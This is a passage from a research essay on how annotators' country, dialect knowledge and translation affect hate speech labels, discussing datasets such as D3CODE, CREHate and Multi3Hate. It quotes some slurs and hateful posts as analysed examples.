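New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority also surveys the public about offensive language. A difference between its rating of a word such as *bugger* and Ofcom's could come from the wording of the question, the answer options or the kind of programme people had in mind. People can find a word unacceptable at teatime but acceptable at eleven at night, even if they think it equally rude at both times. It is safer to compare each regulator's ranking of words with the ranking by annotators from the same country. If the British annotators in a dataset rank the words very differently from Ofcom's respondents, the project should check whom it recruited before it describes their answers as British norms.

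### Where the posts come from

The posts in English hate speech datasets come mostly from a few rich countries. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 29 of them in English, and used tweet coordinates and profile locations to try to establish where the users lived. Most users in the English datasets came from the United States and Britain. Those two countries were overrepresented relative to their share of the world's English speakers, as were Australia and Canada, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented.

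These figures cover only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, because many posts were not tweets and many tweets had no usable location. People in some countries may also be more willing to state where they live. The direction of the result is still plausible because the country shares in the datasets closely follow those on Twitter as a whole (a correlation of 0.99).

Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether dataset builders had reported the origin of both the posts and the annotators. None of the English datasets did, whereas about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic ones reported both and showed at least a partial match between them. The mismatch can be large, as in one collection of English tweets that Tonneau and colleagues mention, where 48% of the annotators were Venezuelan.

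D3CODE has annotators in 21 countries, but none of its posts were collected specifically for any of those countries. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their English comments probably contain little about the social groups, celebrations and politics of particular regions. They list three of the comments that caused the most disagreement between annotators from different regions, out of eight regions in all, and two are about American matters. One claims that a growing majority of Americans support adultery, with abortion and same-sex marriage among its examples. The other calls an unnamed man a child predator and challenges "trumpers" to defend him.

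Most annotators in North America, Western Europe, the Arab region and the Sinosphere did not find the comment about the child predator offensive, while most in the other four regions did. North Americans may have recognised a partisan jab at a politician, while readers elsewhere may have seen an accusation of child abuse, or an insult to Christians, whom the comment also mentions. The same effect might appear in reverse if Americans rated comments about Egyptian or Brazilian politicians, but D3CODE cannot be used to check this.

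CREHate is better balanced, though it still leans towards the United States. SBIC, an older and mostly American collection, supplies 62% of the posts, and each of the other four countries supplies 9%. Lee and colleagues collected no new American posts and used SBIC instead. SBIC includes tweets and 139 posts from Gab and Stormfront, which Lee and colleagues describe as hate sites, while the posts from the other four countries come only from Reddit and from comments on YouTube news channels. The posts from those countries are also newer than SBIC's, dating from 2020 or later.

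### Less agreement on local posts

The countries agreed less on the local posts than on the SBIC posts. The table gives the average share of posts on which two countries had the same majority label, and the F1 score for "hate". The F1 score is twice the number of posts that both countries labeled "hate", divided by the total number of "hate" labels the two countries gave.

| Posts | Number | Agreement between two countries | F1 for "hate" |
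|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 980 | 80.5% | 0.80 |
| All local posts | 600 | 76.2% | 0.68 |
| Australian | 150 | 72.9% | 0.69 |
| British | 150 | 74.9% | 0.69 |
| Singaporean | 150 | 78.3% | 0.66 |
| South African | 150 | 78.5% | 0.66 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the lower F1 score that countries differ more over what counts as hate when the posts are local. But F1 also falls when fewer posts are hateful. If *d* is the share of posts on which two countries' labels differ and *h* is the average share they label "hate", then

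F1 = 1 − *d*/(2*h*)

Based on the published figures, *h*, the share of "hate" labels, was about 50% for the SBIC posts and 37% for the local ones. If the countries had disagreed equally often on both sets, F1 would still have dropped from 0.80 to 0.73. The smaller share of "hate" labels therefore accounts for a little over half of the fall.

A smaller share of "hate" labels makes chance agreement slightly more likely (about 53%, against 50%), so the drop of about four percentage points in overall agreement needs another explanation. The selection of the local posts may account for much of it, since the two trial annotators had disagreed on a third of them. If any two countries agreed on 85% of the posts on which the trial annotators voted alike and 60% of those on which they split, overall agreement would be 76.7% in a set where a third of the posts were split and 80.5% in a set where only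 18% were.

These percentages are invented, but they show that selection alone could produce a drop of the observed size without any difference in culture. Anyone with the trial votes could easily check this by recomputing agreement for the 400 local posts on which both trial annotators voted the same way. If agreement were near 80%, the local origin of the posts would matter much less than it seems to.

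The search method may also have produced posts that are harder to judge. A search for group names and hateful keywords finds arguments about a group as well as abuse of it. SBIC already had labels, which Lee and colleagues could use to keep about two hateful posts for each harmless one. Its posts from hate sites are also probably blatant enough for most people to agree on.

Nearly half of the local posts are comments on news videos, which annotators did not see. "What's she got that stick for" makes little sense without knowing who "she" is. Annotators from the post's own country are more likely to have heard the story, so missing context affects outsiders most, but it can also cause disagreement among annotators from the same country. All the Australian news comments came from Sky News Australia because the other channels that local people suggested did not allow comments. The low agreement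 on Australian posts may partly reflect what that channel's audience argues about.

In CREHate, the countries agreed most on the South African and Singaporean posts, although these were the posts outsiders found most obscure. On average, annotators from the other four countries chose "I don't know" for 9.4% of judgments on South African posts and 7.5% on Singaporean ones, compared with 5.9% on Australian and 4.3% on British posts. This suggests that outsiders' ignorance of local references is not the main cause of disagreement.

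Ignorance may still have had an effect. Annotators from other countries who miss the point of a post may well choose "non-hate" and so agree with each other. If annotators from four countries miss a slur that those from the fifth recognise, six of the ten pairs of countries still have matching labels. If everyone understands the post and the countries split three to two, only four pairs match. High average agreement on a country's posts can therefore mean that annotators from the other countries didn't understand them.

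### Ignorance or norms in four posts

The labels for four CREHate posts show how hard it is to separate ignorance from norms.

| Post | Origin | Labelled "hate" in | Labelled "non-hate" in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black" | South Africa | South Africa | Australia, Britain, Singapore, United States |
| "The special treatment is for real abbos only equality." | Australia | Australia, Britain, South Africa | Singapore, United States |
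| The pikey post | Britain | Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | Australia |
| "Out of all the immigrants how many are gonna go back home?" | Britain | Australia, Britain | Singapore, South Africa, United States |

The rainbow post was most likely labeled differently in South Africa because annotators elsewhere did not recognize a reference. South Africans often call their country the "rainbow nation", and with that in mind the post reads as a complaint that Black people have taken over. Someone who does not know the phrase could think the post is about a picture or a flag. Chance is a possible but weaker explanation. If 30% of people in every country would call the post hateful, a panel of five in South Africa would be the only one to return "hate" about 8% of the time. A vocabulary test would not have revealed the problem, because every word in the post is basic English.

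In the second post, *abbos* is a derogatory Australian term for Aboriginal people. The British and South African labels were "hate", like the Australian one, so the annotators there did not simply ignore the word, though this doesn't prove that they recognised the slur. Some may have known it, but others could have guessed from the sentence, which pairs a group with "special treatment", a common complaint about minorities.

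Singapore and the United States labelled the abbos post "non-hate" but the pikey post "hate", so a general tolerance of foreign slurs cannot explain both labels. The difference may be that the wording of the pikey post makes it clear that the word is an insult, whereas the abbos post is garbled, and a reader who doesn't know the word could take it as a statement about who should qualify for some benefit. The idea that readers guessed from context fits the labels better than a difference in norms does, but it does not explain why Australia was the exception on the pikey post.

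The question about immigrants contains neither slang nor a local name, so it is the best candidate for a norm disagreement. Still, people in the two countries may have understood it differently. Many Britons will associate it with "go home", a familiar racist taunt. In Singapore, where much of the workforce is foreign and on temporary permits, it could be an ordinary question about how many workers will leave. The gap would be a norm disagreement if Singaporeans recognised the taunt and accepted it, but a difference in understanding if they did not recognise it.

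Chance could also have produced any of the three-to-two splits. If 70% of people in every country would call a post hateful, the majority verdicts of five panels of five people would split three to two about 19% of the time. These readings are therefore hypotheses to test with more annotators.

### Dialect and the software that finds posts

A project can run a classifier over a large collection and keep the posts it flags, instead of searching for keywords. Davani and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to find D3CODE's comments with moral sentiments. This saves money, but if the classifier works better on one variety of English than on the others, it will miss some posts and misclassify others before any annotator sees them.

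In *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, Wong (2024) applied an existing hate speech detector to tweets from New Zealand. It flagged posts containing *bugger*, *digger* and *stagger*, which made rural areas appear to have more hate speech than the national average. The detector probably flagged these words because they end in the same letters as a racial slur. A project that used it to find hateful New Zealand posts would have collected many harmless posts about farming.

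The same detector also made errors within the United States. Davidson and colleagues built it in 2017 from tweets found by searching for slurs and profanities. As Wong recounts, research published two years later showed that it misclassified African American English as hateful or offensive. Members of a group often use a slur among themselves without hostility, and a keyword search collects these friendly tweets along with the abusive ones.

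The episode matters for CREHate because SBIC includes tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. American nationality is a poor guide to who can judge such posts. About 7% of CREHate's American annotators were Black. If they did an even share of the work, about 71% of the posts had no Black annotator on the American panel. Not every Black American speaks African American English, and some other Americans do, but the American majority label on a tweet in that variety mostly reflects how White Americans read it. The South African panel, though mostly Black, had no reason to know the variety either. A gap between the two countries on these tweets could therefore come from different guesses by annotators who don't know the variety.

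In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to judge the replies. The speakers rated replies to eight of the varieties, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, 25% worse for demeaning content and 9% worse for comprehension than replies to standard American and British English. GPT-4 understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 but produced more stereotypes when told to imitate the writer's style. Both models are now old, and the researchers tested conversation rather than hate speech labels. Still, the results suggest that a model that understands a variety better may not treat its speakers more fairly, so a project should test a newer model for both before using it to select posts.

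Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, tested knowledge of slang more directly. They collected 313 Australian and 64 Indian slang terms, such as *prepone*, Indian English for moving an event to an earlier time. They then removed each term from example sentences and asked seven language models to fill the gap. The models supplied the exact term in only 2% of cases, or 4% when told to use slang from the right variety. When the models chose from four terms, accuracy rose to 49%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models did better on Indian slang (54%) than on Australian (44%).

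The low scores for filling the gap understate what the models know, because a sensible synonym counted as wrong. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. But small models are cheap to run over millions of comments, which makes them attractive for finding candidate posts. The result for Australian slang is a warning that a model can struggle even with a rich country's native variety of English. None of the tests required a model to judge whether a term was offensive, and a model that can complete a sentence with a slang word may still misjudge how rude it is.

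### Collecting posts from every country

A project that compares five countries should collect local posts in all five, including the United States, from similar sources and the same years. Annotators from every country should then rate all the posts. Suppose that Britons call 50% of the British posts and 40% of the Australian ones hateful, while Australians call 40% of the British posts and 50% of the Australian ones hateful. Australians would look lenient if the project used only British posts, and strict if it used only Australian ones. Using both sets shows that annotators are stricter on posts from their own country. This suggests that local knowledge matters, though people may also care more about insults to groups they live among.

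Tonneau and colleagues recommend either searching for local words or collecting posts only from users known to be in a country. Searching for local words finds hateful posts with little effort, but it also fills the dataset with slurs. Wong found that a classifier trained on posts from a slur search learned to rely on the slurs, so it could miss hostility expressed in ordinary words. Sampling by location finds such posts, as well as references like the rainbow one that nobody thought to put on a keyword list. But most posts found this way are harmless, so annotators must read many more. Combining the two methods is sensible if the project records how it found each post and reports the results for each method separately.

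Trial votes help ensure that a set contains some hateful posts. A project that uses them to select posts should publish the votes and apply the same selection rule to every country's posts. Otherwise, a difference in agreement between two sets may reflect only how many disputed posts each contains.

### A glossary for half the annotators

A randomised glossary can show how much of the difference between countries' ratings comes from unfamiliar words. Within each country, a random half of the annotators see the post with short explanations of local words and references, while the other half see only the post. D3CODE similarly showed half of its annotators a definition of "extremely offensive", but this explained the rating scale, not the words in the comments.

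Here is an invented result for a post like the pikey one, with the share of annotators who call it hateful.

| | Britain | Australia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without glossary | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| With glossary | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

The glossary reduces the gap by 28 points, so most of the gap came from Australians not knowing the word. The remaining 12 points could come from a disagreement about norms or from other confounds, such as different kinds of people in the two samples. With 100 annotators in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the reduction is about 17 points. Panels of five are far too small to measure this, so a project would need either large groups for a few posts or an average over many posts.

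The wording of a glossary entry can influence the annotator's rating. Defining a word as "a slur for Gypsies and Irish Travellers" practically gives away the label, while "a British word for Gypsies and Irish Travellers" leaves out the contempt that British readers hear in it. One solution is to split annotators into three groups. The first gets no explanation, the second is told whom the word refers to, and the third is also told how people in Britain use it. If Australian ratings rise only in the third group, Australians needed to learn about British usage before they could judge the post as British readers do. Some of them might also be deferring to British opinion, and the experiment cannot separate this from better understanding.

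Explaining a word also draws attention to it. The British ratings help to measure this effect, because most British annotators already know the word. If their ratings rise by ten points when they see the glossary, some of the Australian increase probably has the same cause. As another precaution, researchers can explain a harmless word from the same post to the annotators who don't see the real glossary entry.

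### Asking whether annotators know the word

A word-knowledge question is cheaper than a glossary experiment and shows which words need one. After annotators have rated a post, they choose the meaning of a word from four options. Asking beforehand would give away that the word is important. Some correct answers will be guesses, but if those who don't know the word guess at random and *c* is the share of correct answers, the share who actually know it is

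*k* = (4*c* − 1)/3

If 55% of Australians choose the right meaning of *pikey* from four options, only about 40% know it, and the other 15% guessed correctly. The wrong options should include the word's meanings in other countries, because annotators who choose one of those meanings have probably misread the post without realising it.

A project can then compare ratings from Britons and Australians who know the word. This comparison is useful but not decisive, because Australians who know British slang may have lived in Britain or watched a lot of British television, and may have picked up British norms along with the vocabulary. Dewaele (2017), in *Glimpses of semantic restructuring of English emotion-laden words*, examined whether living abroad affects how Americans understand and rate British and American words. Annotation projects could likewise ask people where they have lived and which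 countries' television they watch. If Australians who know the word rate the post much as the British do, but Australians who learn its meaning from the glossary still rate it lower, exposure to British life is a likely reason for the difference.

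## Translating posts for annotators in other countries

A glossary can help annotators who read English but don't know a local word. Annotators who can't read English need a translation, which can change how offensive a post is.

### What changes in translation

Suppose a project translated the pikey post into German and Spanish. Neither language has an everyday slur for Irish Travellers, and writing out "Irish Traveller" would lose the insult. A German translator might instead choose *Zigeuner*, an old word for Sinti and Roma that many Germans avoid because of its association with Nazi persecution. A Spanish translator might choose *gitano*, the ordinary word for a Roma person, which many Spanish Roma use for themselves. Germans would then read a harsher post than Spaniards, and both would read about a different group from the one in the original.

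Swearwords are also hard to match in strength. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) translated English sentences for testing hate speech detection software into Southeast Asian languages. One sentence complains about "fucking sirens", and the Tagalog version uses *putang ina*, which literally calls someone's mother a whore. This is a sensible choice because Filipinos use the phrase as a general expletive, but it may be ruder or milder than "fucking".

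Sometimes grammar forces a translator to make a choice that the English writer never made. Hindi has three words for "you", so the translator of an English insult has to pick one, and the most familiar, *tū*, can sound contemptuous when said to a stranger. Hindi verbs also agree with the gender of their subject, so "you can't drive" has to address either a man or a woman. With the feminine form, a taunt at a bad driver can turn into a joke about women drivers.

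Irony often depends on a set phrase. Many Americans recognise "bless her heart" as a polite way of calling someone a fool, but someone reading a word-for-word German translation may take it as kindness. Puns usually disappear in translation. A joke that relies on the two meanings of *race* doesn't work in German, which uses separate words for the contest (*Rennen*) and the group (*Rasse*).

Few of these changes are mistakes, so checking a translation for errors will not remove them.

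### How the Multi3Hate memes reached each country

Bui and colleagues started with English captions and took these steps:

1. They collected captions from a website where users add text to stock images, and chose 45 images on their social and political topics.
2. They removed captions in other languages and used the language model Llama 3 to look for captions that were hateful only in combination with the image.
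3. Two fluent English speakers marked each caption as wordplay or not. Only captions that both considered free of wordplay stayed in, which left 450.
4. Google Translate produced German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions.
5. Two native speakers of each language, also fluent in English, checked and corrected the translations in two rounds. The new captions then went onto the original images.
6. Annotators from each country judged a fifth of the 450 memes, with two judgments per meme. Bui and colleagues used these to select 300, of which 40% had two votes for "hate", 40% had two for "non-hate" and 20% had one of each.
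7. At least five annotators in every country labelled each of the 300 memes in their own language.

The table shows how many of the 300 memes each country's majority label classed as hate speech.

| Country | Captions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English (original) | 51% |
| Mexico | Spanish | 55% |
| Germany | German | 59% |
| India | Hindi | 60% |
| China | Mandarin | 63% |

Because of the selection in step 6, these figures do not show how common hateful memes are in any country. They can show which country's annotators applied the label more readily, but they can't separate the effect of country from that of language, since annotators in India did not rate the English captions and those in the United States did not rate the Hindi ones. Annotators outside the United States also read the instructions and the definition of hate speech in translation.

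The Americans were the only annotators who read the original captions, and they had the lowest rate. This could be because Americans are more tolerant of such memes, or because the translations lost some of the humour and read more harshly. It could also be a coincidence, since one of the five countries had to have the lowest rate.

Translation probably doesn't explain some individual gaps. The caption about New Year in Cologne uses plain, easily translated words, so the German label probably reflects what Germans knew about the event. Bui and colleagues later interviewed bilingual people, who attributed only about 5% of the disagreements between the United States and India to language errors, though they might not have counted a slight shift in tone as an error.

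Under the guidelines, checkers had to reject a translation that failed to convey the original's tone or style, and translate or adapt idioms as needed. But they could only mark a translation as correct or false, so they couldn't record that a caption had become slightly ruder. A project could measure this by asking a few bilingual people to score the rudeness of the original and the translation separately.

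Removing wordplay made the translations more reliable, but it means the percentages in the table apply only to memes that translate easily. Puns and double meanings are a common way to insult a group while being able to deny it, and people may well disagree about them more than about open abuse. A project that uses such a filter should publish how many posts it removed and have people rate a sample of those posts in the original language.

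### Word-for-word sentences and missing insults

Ng and colleagues started with 655 short English templates, which were easier to translate than memes. Each template was written to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and most had a gap for the name of a group. Language models drafted Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese versions, and two native speakers per language corrected the drafts. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, the translators first worked through one template of each type with local experts, then gave the models finished translations as examples for the rest.

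Other native speakers then judged the completed sentences and still found problems in all four languages. In Indonesian, the sentences that sounded unnatural were usually too long, and many were word-for-word translations from English. Some lacked the casual tone the task called for, although annotators from different cities disagreed about this. Those from Jakarta sometimes found *dan* ("and") too formal where those from Surabaya did not. Some insults had no Indonesian equivalent.

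When translated into Thai, some harmless sentences sounded very aggressive, while some slurs were not rude enough to make a sentence hateful. If a Thai dataset contained both kinds of error in similar numbers, its average rating could match the English one even though many sentences had become more or less offensive.

About 5% of the sentences that annotators checked made no sense to them, because of translation errors or a poor cultural fit. Ng and colleagues had already left out some types of sentence, including those that depend on reclaimed slurs, because the languages had no counterparts. They also dropped one Thai template because they couldn't find a suitable translation.

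They kept a sentence only if all three annotators gave it the same label as the English template and nobody flagged it as unnatural or unclear. This rule is reasonable for testing software, which requires sentences with a known answer. Using it to compare countries would be a mistake, because it also removes sentences that Thais understand but judge differently.

### Measured changes in toxicity

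Automatic measurements suggest that machine translation seldom makes a text much more toxic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports a test in 207 languages. A classifier scored each source text and its translation, and any increase counted as added toxicity. The new systems and the older ones used for comparison mostly preserved the toxicity of the source. The remaining differences were small but similar across systems, so they may not be random.

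In an earlier test, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) used template sentences about people's characteristics in eight languages. Translation added toxicity in at most 1.7% of cases according to one automatic detector and 2.3% according to another. Sentences about ability were the most affected in translations from English, and sentences about body type were the most affected in translations into English. Translating a dataset with many posts about disabled people could therefore add toxicity more often than it did in the test overall.

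If the 2.3% rate applied to Multi3Hate, about seven of its 300 memes would have errors of this kind, and the human checkers probably corrected some of those. The nine-point gap between the United States and India amounts to 27 memes, so these errors could explain only part of it.

But these percentages count only added toxicity, and a translation that weakens a slur can also create a gap between countries. They also rest on automatic scores, and a classifier may give a sentence and its translation the same score even if a native speaker would find the translation too formal to be a real insult or too aggressive to be harmless. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that translation can introduce or obscure toxic content, and recommends treating it as a design choice instead of a neutral preparatory step. A project has to collect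 human ratings of both versions to find out how much translation changes people's judgments.

### Four ways to choose the text

A project can avoid translation, translate closely, have local writers adapt the posts, or collect separate posts in each language.

| Option | What is comparable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| English for everyone | Ratings of identical text | People who don't read English, and equal familiarity with the wording |
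| Literal translation | Ratings of the same claim about the same group | Natural wording, and often tone and strength |
| Adaptation by local writers | Ratings of posts that sound equally natural | Identical content |
| Separate local posts | How each population judges posts from its own surroundings | Comparison of the same post across countries |

Showing all annotators the posts in English is the best choice if the project studies people who moderate English text, but not if the goal is to describe whole populations.

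Literal translation works best for posts that offend through what they claim. A statement that members of some religion should not be allowed to vote means much the same in Hindi and German. Literal translation works less well for insults, whose effect depends on the exact word.

Adaptation produces more natural insults, but the writer has to decide what should stay the same. Suppose people in one country find insults to someone's mother far worse than people in another do. A writer adapting a post for the first country, and trying to keep it as offensive as the original, will replace such an insult with a milder one. Annotators in the two countries may then give equal ratings, which would hide a real disagreement about norms. To prevent this, the instructions should fix the target, the claim and the kind of insult, and tell writers not to adjust for how offensive the result seems. Having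 two writers adapt each post independently would also show how much the ratings depend on the writer.

Freer rewriting can also lose the point of the original. Ng and colleagues had a language model write new sentences in local slang, using approved translations as examples. Native speakers then assessed a sample, including whether each sentence still belonged to the intended type, such as a direct threat or hate phrased as a question. The average score for this, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 in Indonesian and 0.70 in Thai, the highest of the four languages. Human writers would probably do better, but a project should still check their versions against the original.

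Collecting separate posts in each language avoids translation. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, warn that translation can lose social and cultural context, and argue for native-speaker annotators and local involvement in defining hate speech. Local collections also include the mix of languages people use online. Ng and colleagues preferred translations in a single language, although they note that switching between languages is common in Southeast Asian posts.

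The drawback is that separate collections can differ in almost every respect. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) combined existing datasets in 14 languages to test whether software trained on hate speech in one language works in another. The Arabic posts came from Twitter between 2016 and 2018, the Malay ones from Twitter in 2022 and 2023, and the Bengali ones from YouTube and Facebook. The original label schemes differed too, so Bokaei and colleagues kept the hate speech labels and counted everything else as non-hate. Where they had enough posts, they also selected roughly equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful ones.

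These choices suit their purpose, but nobody could use the data to compare how strict Arabic and Malay speakers are. The proportion of hateful posts depends on how the researchers selected the posts, and any other difference could come from the platform, the year or the label scheme.

Researchers who want to compare countries can collect posts locally in every language and translate each one into all the other languages. Multi3Hate has only translations from English. If Americans also rated translations of memes from Hindi websites, and still labelled fewer of them as hate speech than Indians who read the originals, harsher-sounding translations could not be the main reason for the low American rate.

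### A crossed design for the nine-point gap

In a crossed design, people in at least one country rate the posts in two languages, so the language changes while the country stays the same. For Multi3Hate, this would mean recruiting Indians who read both Hindi and English well. Each person would rate half the memes in Hindi and the other half in English, with the halves drawn at random for each person. Each annotator, strict or lenient, would then count equally in both versions, and nobody would see the same meme twice and repeat an earlier answer. The instructions should stay in one language, or their effect can't be separated from that of the captions.

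The 56% in this table is invented, while the other two figures are from Bui and colleagues.

| Annotators | Captions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 51% |
| India | English | 56% (invented) |
| India | Hindi | 60% |

The gap divides into two parts:

- Language part: 60 − 56 = 4 points
- Country part: 56 − 51 = 5 points

If the invented figure were 63%, the language part would be −3 points and the country part 12, so the translation would have hidden some of the difference between the countries. In a real study, both Indian figures should come from the same bilingual people, because the Hindi figure for bilingual people may not be 60%.

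The split can also depend on which country the bilingual annotators come from. Suppose Americans who read Hindi labelled 53% of the Hindi memes as hate speech (another invented figure). The language part would then be 53 − 51 = 2 points and the country part 60 − 53 = 7 points. The two calculations give the same result only if changing the language has the same effect in both countries. If the effects differ, a project should report both splits. Most Americans who read Hindi have family ties to India, so they don't represent other Americans well.

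The country part still includes differences in education, age and recruitment, so it is not a measure of norm disagreement. The language part includes both changes in the text and the weaker emotional force that English insults may have for people who learned English later in life.

Back-translation can help isolate the changes in the text. A translator who has not seen the originals turns the Hindi captions back into English, and a random half of the American annotators read these versions. If they label 54% of the back-translated memes as hate speech, and the other half label 51% of the originals, some of the tone has probably changed in translation. This test requires no bilingual annotators, but the second translation can add changes of its own or undo those of the first.

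Averages can also hide changes in individual memes. The American and Indian labels agreed on 67% of the 300 memes, so they differed on about 99. Indian annotators labeled 27 more memes as hate speech overall, which means about 63 were labeled hate speech only in India and about 36 only in the United States. A translation that made some captions harsher and others milder could change dozens of labels without changing the average. A crossed study should therefore count how many labels change between the Hindi and English versions, and compare that with how many change between two Indian panels reading the same version.

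It also needs more data than Multi3Hate has. Bui and colleagues drew random groups of five annotators from all the countries, and two such groups agreed on 79% of memes on average. If two Indian panels of five agreed equally often on the same text, about 63 labels would differ by chance. The margin of error on the language part would then be about five points, so the invented language part of four points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,000 memes with panels of this size, or fewer memes with larger panels.

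### Why bilingual annotators may not represent the country

Bilingual Indians generally have more schooling and more contact with English-language media than other Indians. Nearly all the Indian annotators for Multi3Hate were graduates, so most were probably bilingual. A crossed study could therefore explain their labels fairly well, but the split it finds might not apply to Indians who read only Hindi.

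One reason is that bilingual readers can make up for a poor translation. If a Hindi caption is a stiff version of an English joke, they may recognise the English phrase behind it and understand the joke, while someone who reads only Hindi sees an odd or hostile sentence. The language part would then be too small for people who read only Hindi. The people who check translations have the same advantage as bilingual readers. Ng and colleagues' translators were students or recent graduates in their twenties whose English was good enough for an English-medium university. A useful extra check is to ask someone who knows no English to explain a translated post in their own words.

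Bilingual people may also apply different standards in each language. An Indian who uses English at work and on American websites, but Hindi with parents and neighbours, might tolerate a joke in English and object to it in Hindi. Part of the four-point language effect would then come from norms about what people may say in each language, even if the translation were perfect.

A project can test whether the results extend beyond bilingual people by having Indians who read only Hindi rate two sets of posts, one translated from English and one originally written in Hindi. It can then compare their ratings with those of bilingual Indians. If the two groups agree on the original Hindi posts but not on the translated ones, the translation probably caused the disagreement. If they differ by a similar amount on both sets, they probably differ in their norms or in how they use the label, and better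 translation would not remove the difference.

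## Measuring variation within and between countries

In D3CODE, annotators' countries account for about 3% of the variation in ratings, yet nearly every pair of regions differs significantly. Splitting a rating into the parts that make it high or low helps explain how both results can be correct.

### The parts of a rating

A common statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = *m* + *P* + *C* + *A* + *I* + *e*

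- *m* is the overall mean of all ratings.
- *P*, the post effect, is how far this post's average lies above or below the overall mean.
- *C*, the country effect, is how much higher or lower annotators from this country rate across all posts.
- *A*, the annotator effect, is how much higher or lower this person rates than compatriots do.
- *I*, the post-by-country interaction, is how far the country's rating of this post departs from what *P* and *C* predict.
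- *e*, the residual, is everything else, including this person's particular reaction to this post and any slips.

Suppose an Egyptian annotator rates a comment 3, which might break down as 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1. The comment is ruder than most (0.9), Egyptians are slightly strict (0.2), this annotator is stricter than the average Egyptian (0.6), and Egyptians mind this comment more than their general strictness would suggest (0.4).

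Each part except *m* varies, and the between-country share is the variance of the country effects divided by the total variance:

between-country share = Var(*C*) / [Var(*P*) + Var(*C*) + Var(*A*) + Var(*I*) + Var(*e*)]

An analyst can separate *A* from *e* only if each annotator rates several posts, and *I* from *e* only if several annotators from each country rate the same post.

### Small shares and significant tests

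Davani and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the D3CODE ratings. Individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, countries for 2.9% and the eight regions for 0.7%. The remaining 56.9% comes from the posts, the residual and any post-by-country interaction, which they do not report separately.

The total variance on the 0-to-4 scale is about 1.8, judging by the standard deviations reported for four of the regions. Applying these percentages to that variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.84 points for the annotator effects and 0.23 for the country effects. Two people from the same country typically differ by almost a whole point in their average rating, and two countries by about a quarter of a point.

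In the early study *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had workers from 50 countries score the same social media comments for toxicity. Across 18,125 ratings, the differences between countries were highly significant, but scores again varied more between individuals than between countries.

A significance test shows how sure we can be that a difference is not zero, which depends on the sample size as well as the size of the difference. This is why Davani and colleagues' tests look much more impressive than their variance shares. A test for any difference between the regions gave *F*(7, 7515) = 31.48, *p* < 0.001, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly.

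The two regions furthest apart are Arab Culture, with a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 1.48, and the Sinosphere, with 0.80 and 1.22. (Oceania has the same mean as the Sinosphere and gives nearly the same result.) The standardised difference is the gap between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

- Gap: 1.19 − 0.80 = 0.39
- Pooled standard deviation: √[(1.48² + 1.22²)/2] = 1.36
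- Standardised difference: 0.39/1.36 = 0.29

The Arab region and the Sinosphere have the average ratings that are furthest apart, yet they differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from the Arab region would be higher than a random one from the Sinosphere about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the regions did not differ.

The gap of 0.39 points is statistically reliable because each region has more than 500 annotators. With that many, the standard error of a regional mean is about 0.84/√500, or 0.04 points, and that of the gap is about 0.05. The gap is more than seven times its standard error.

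This calculation treats the countries as fixed. The data include only two to four countries per region, and a different choice would have produced different means. If we treat the three Arab and four Sinosphere countries as samples from their regions, the standard error of the gap rises to about 0.18. The largest gap would then be only just significant, and most of the others would not be significant. The published tests are good evidence of differences between the groups of countries that took part, but weaker evidence of differences between the regions.

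Averages differ more between countries than between regions. Those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina are more than 0.4 standard deviations above China's, though the unusual Chinese sample makes these gaps hard to interpret.

### How much a shared background tells us

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared yes/no labels only among people who had judged the same post, to exclude differences between posts. They calculated how much of the remaining variation each trait explained on its own, correcting the estimate for bias. For D3CODE, the traits were region, country, age, gender and socio-economic status, and none explained more than 6.2% of that variation.

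They do not say which trait reached 6.2%, so the figure is only an upper limit for country. In two other datasets, DICES and POPQUORN, the upper limits were 1.7% and 2.6%, but the traits were gender, race, age and education.

Wang and colleagues' 6.2% is compatible with Davani and colleagues' 2.9% because the two percentages have different denominators. If posts accounted for 30% of the variance in D3CODE, 2.9% of the total would be 4.1% of the rest. The 6.2% probably also includes some post-by-country interaction, since two groups can differ on a post because one is stricter in general or because they view that post differently.

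They also found that two annotators who had judged the same post gave it the same label 63 to 71% of the time overall, and that sharing a trait raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points. Knowing that two annotators are both Brazilian therefore does very little to help predict whether they will agree.

All these shares depend on which posts a project chooses. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle. Half of D3CODE's comments came from the middle of the toxicity range, which probably made individual differences look larger than they would in a random sample. Adding many blatantly abusive and plainly harmless comments could double the total variance. The 2.9% share would then fall to about 1.5%, even if the countries differed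 by as many points as before. A project should therefore report the standard deviation of the country effects in scale points as well as the share.

### The random-group test

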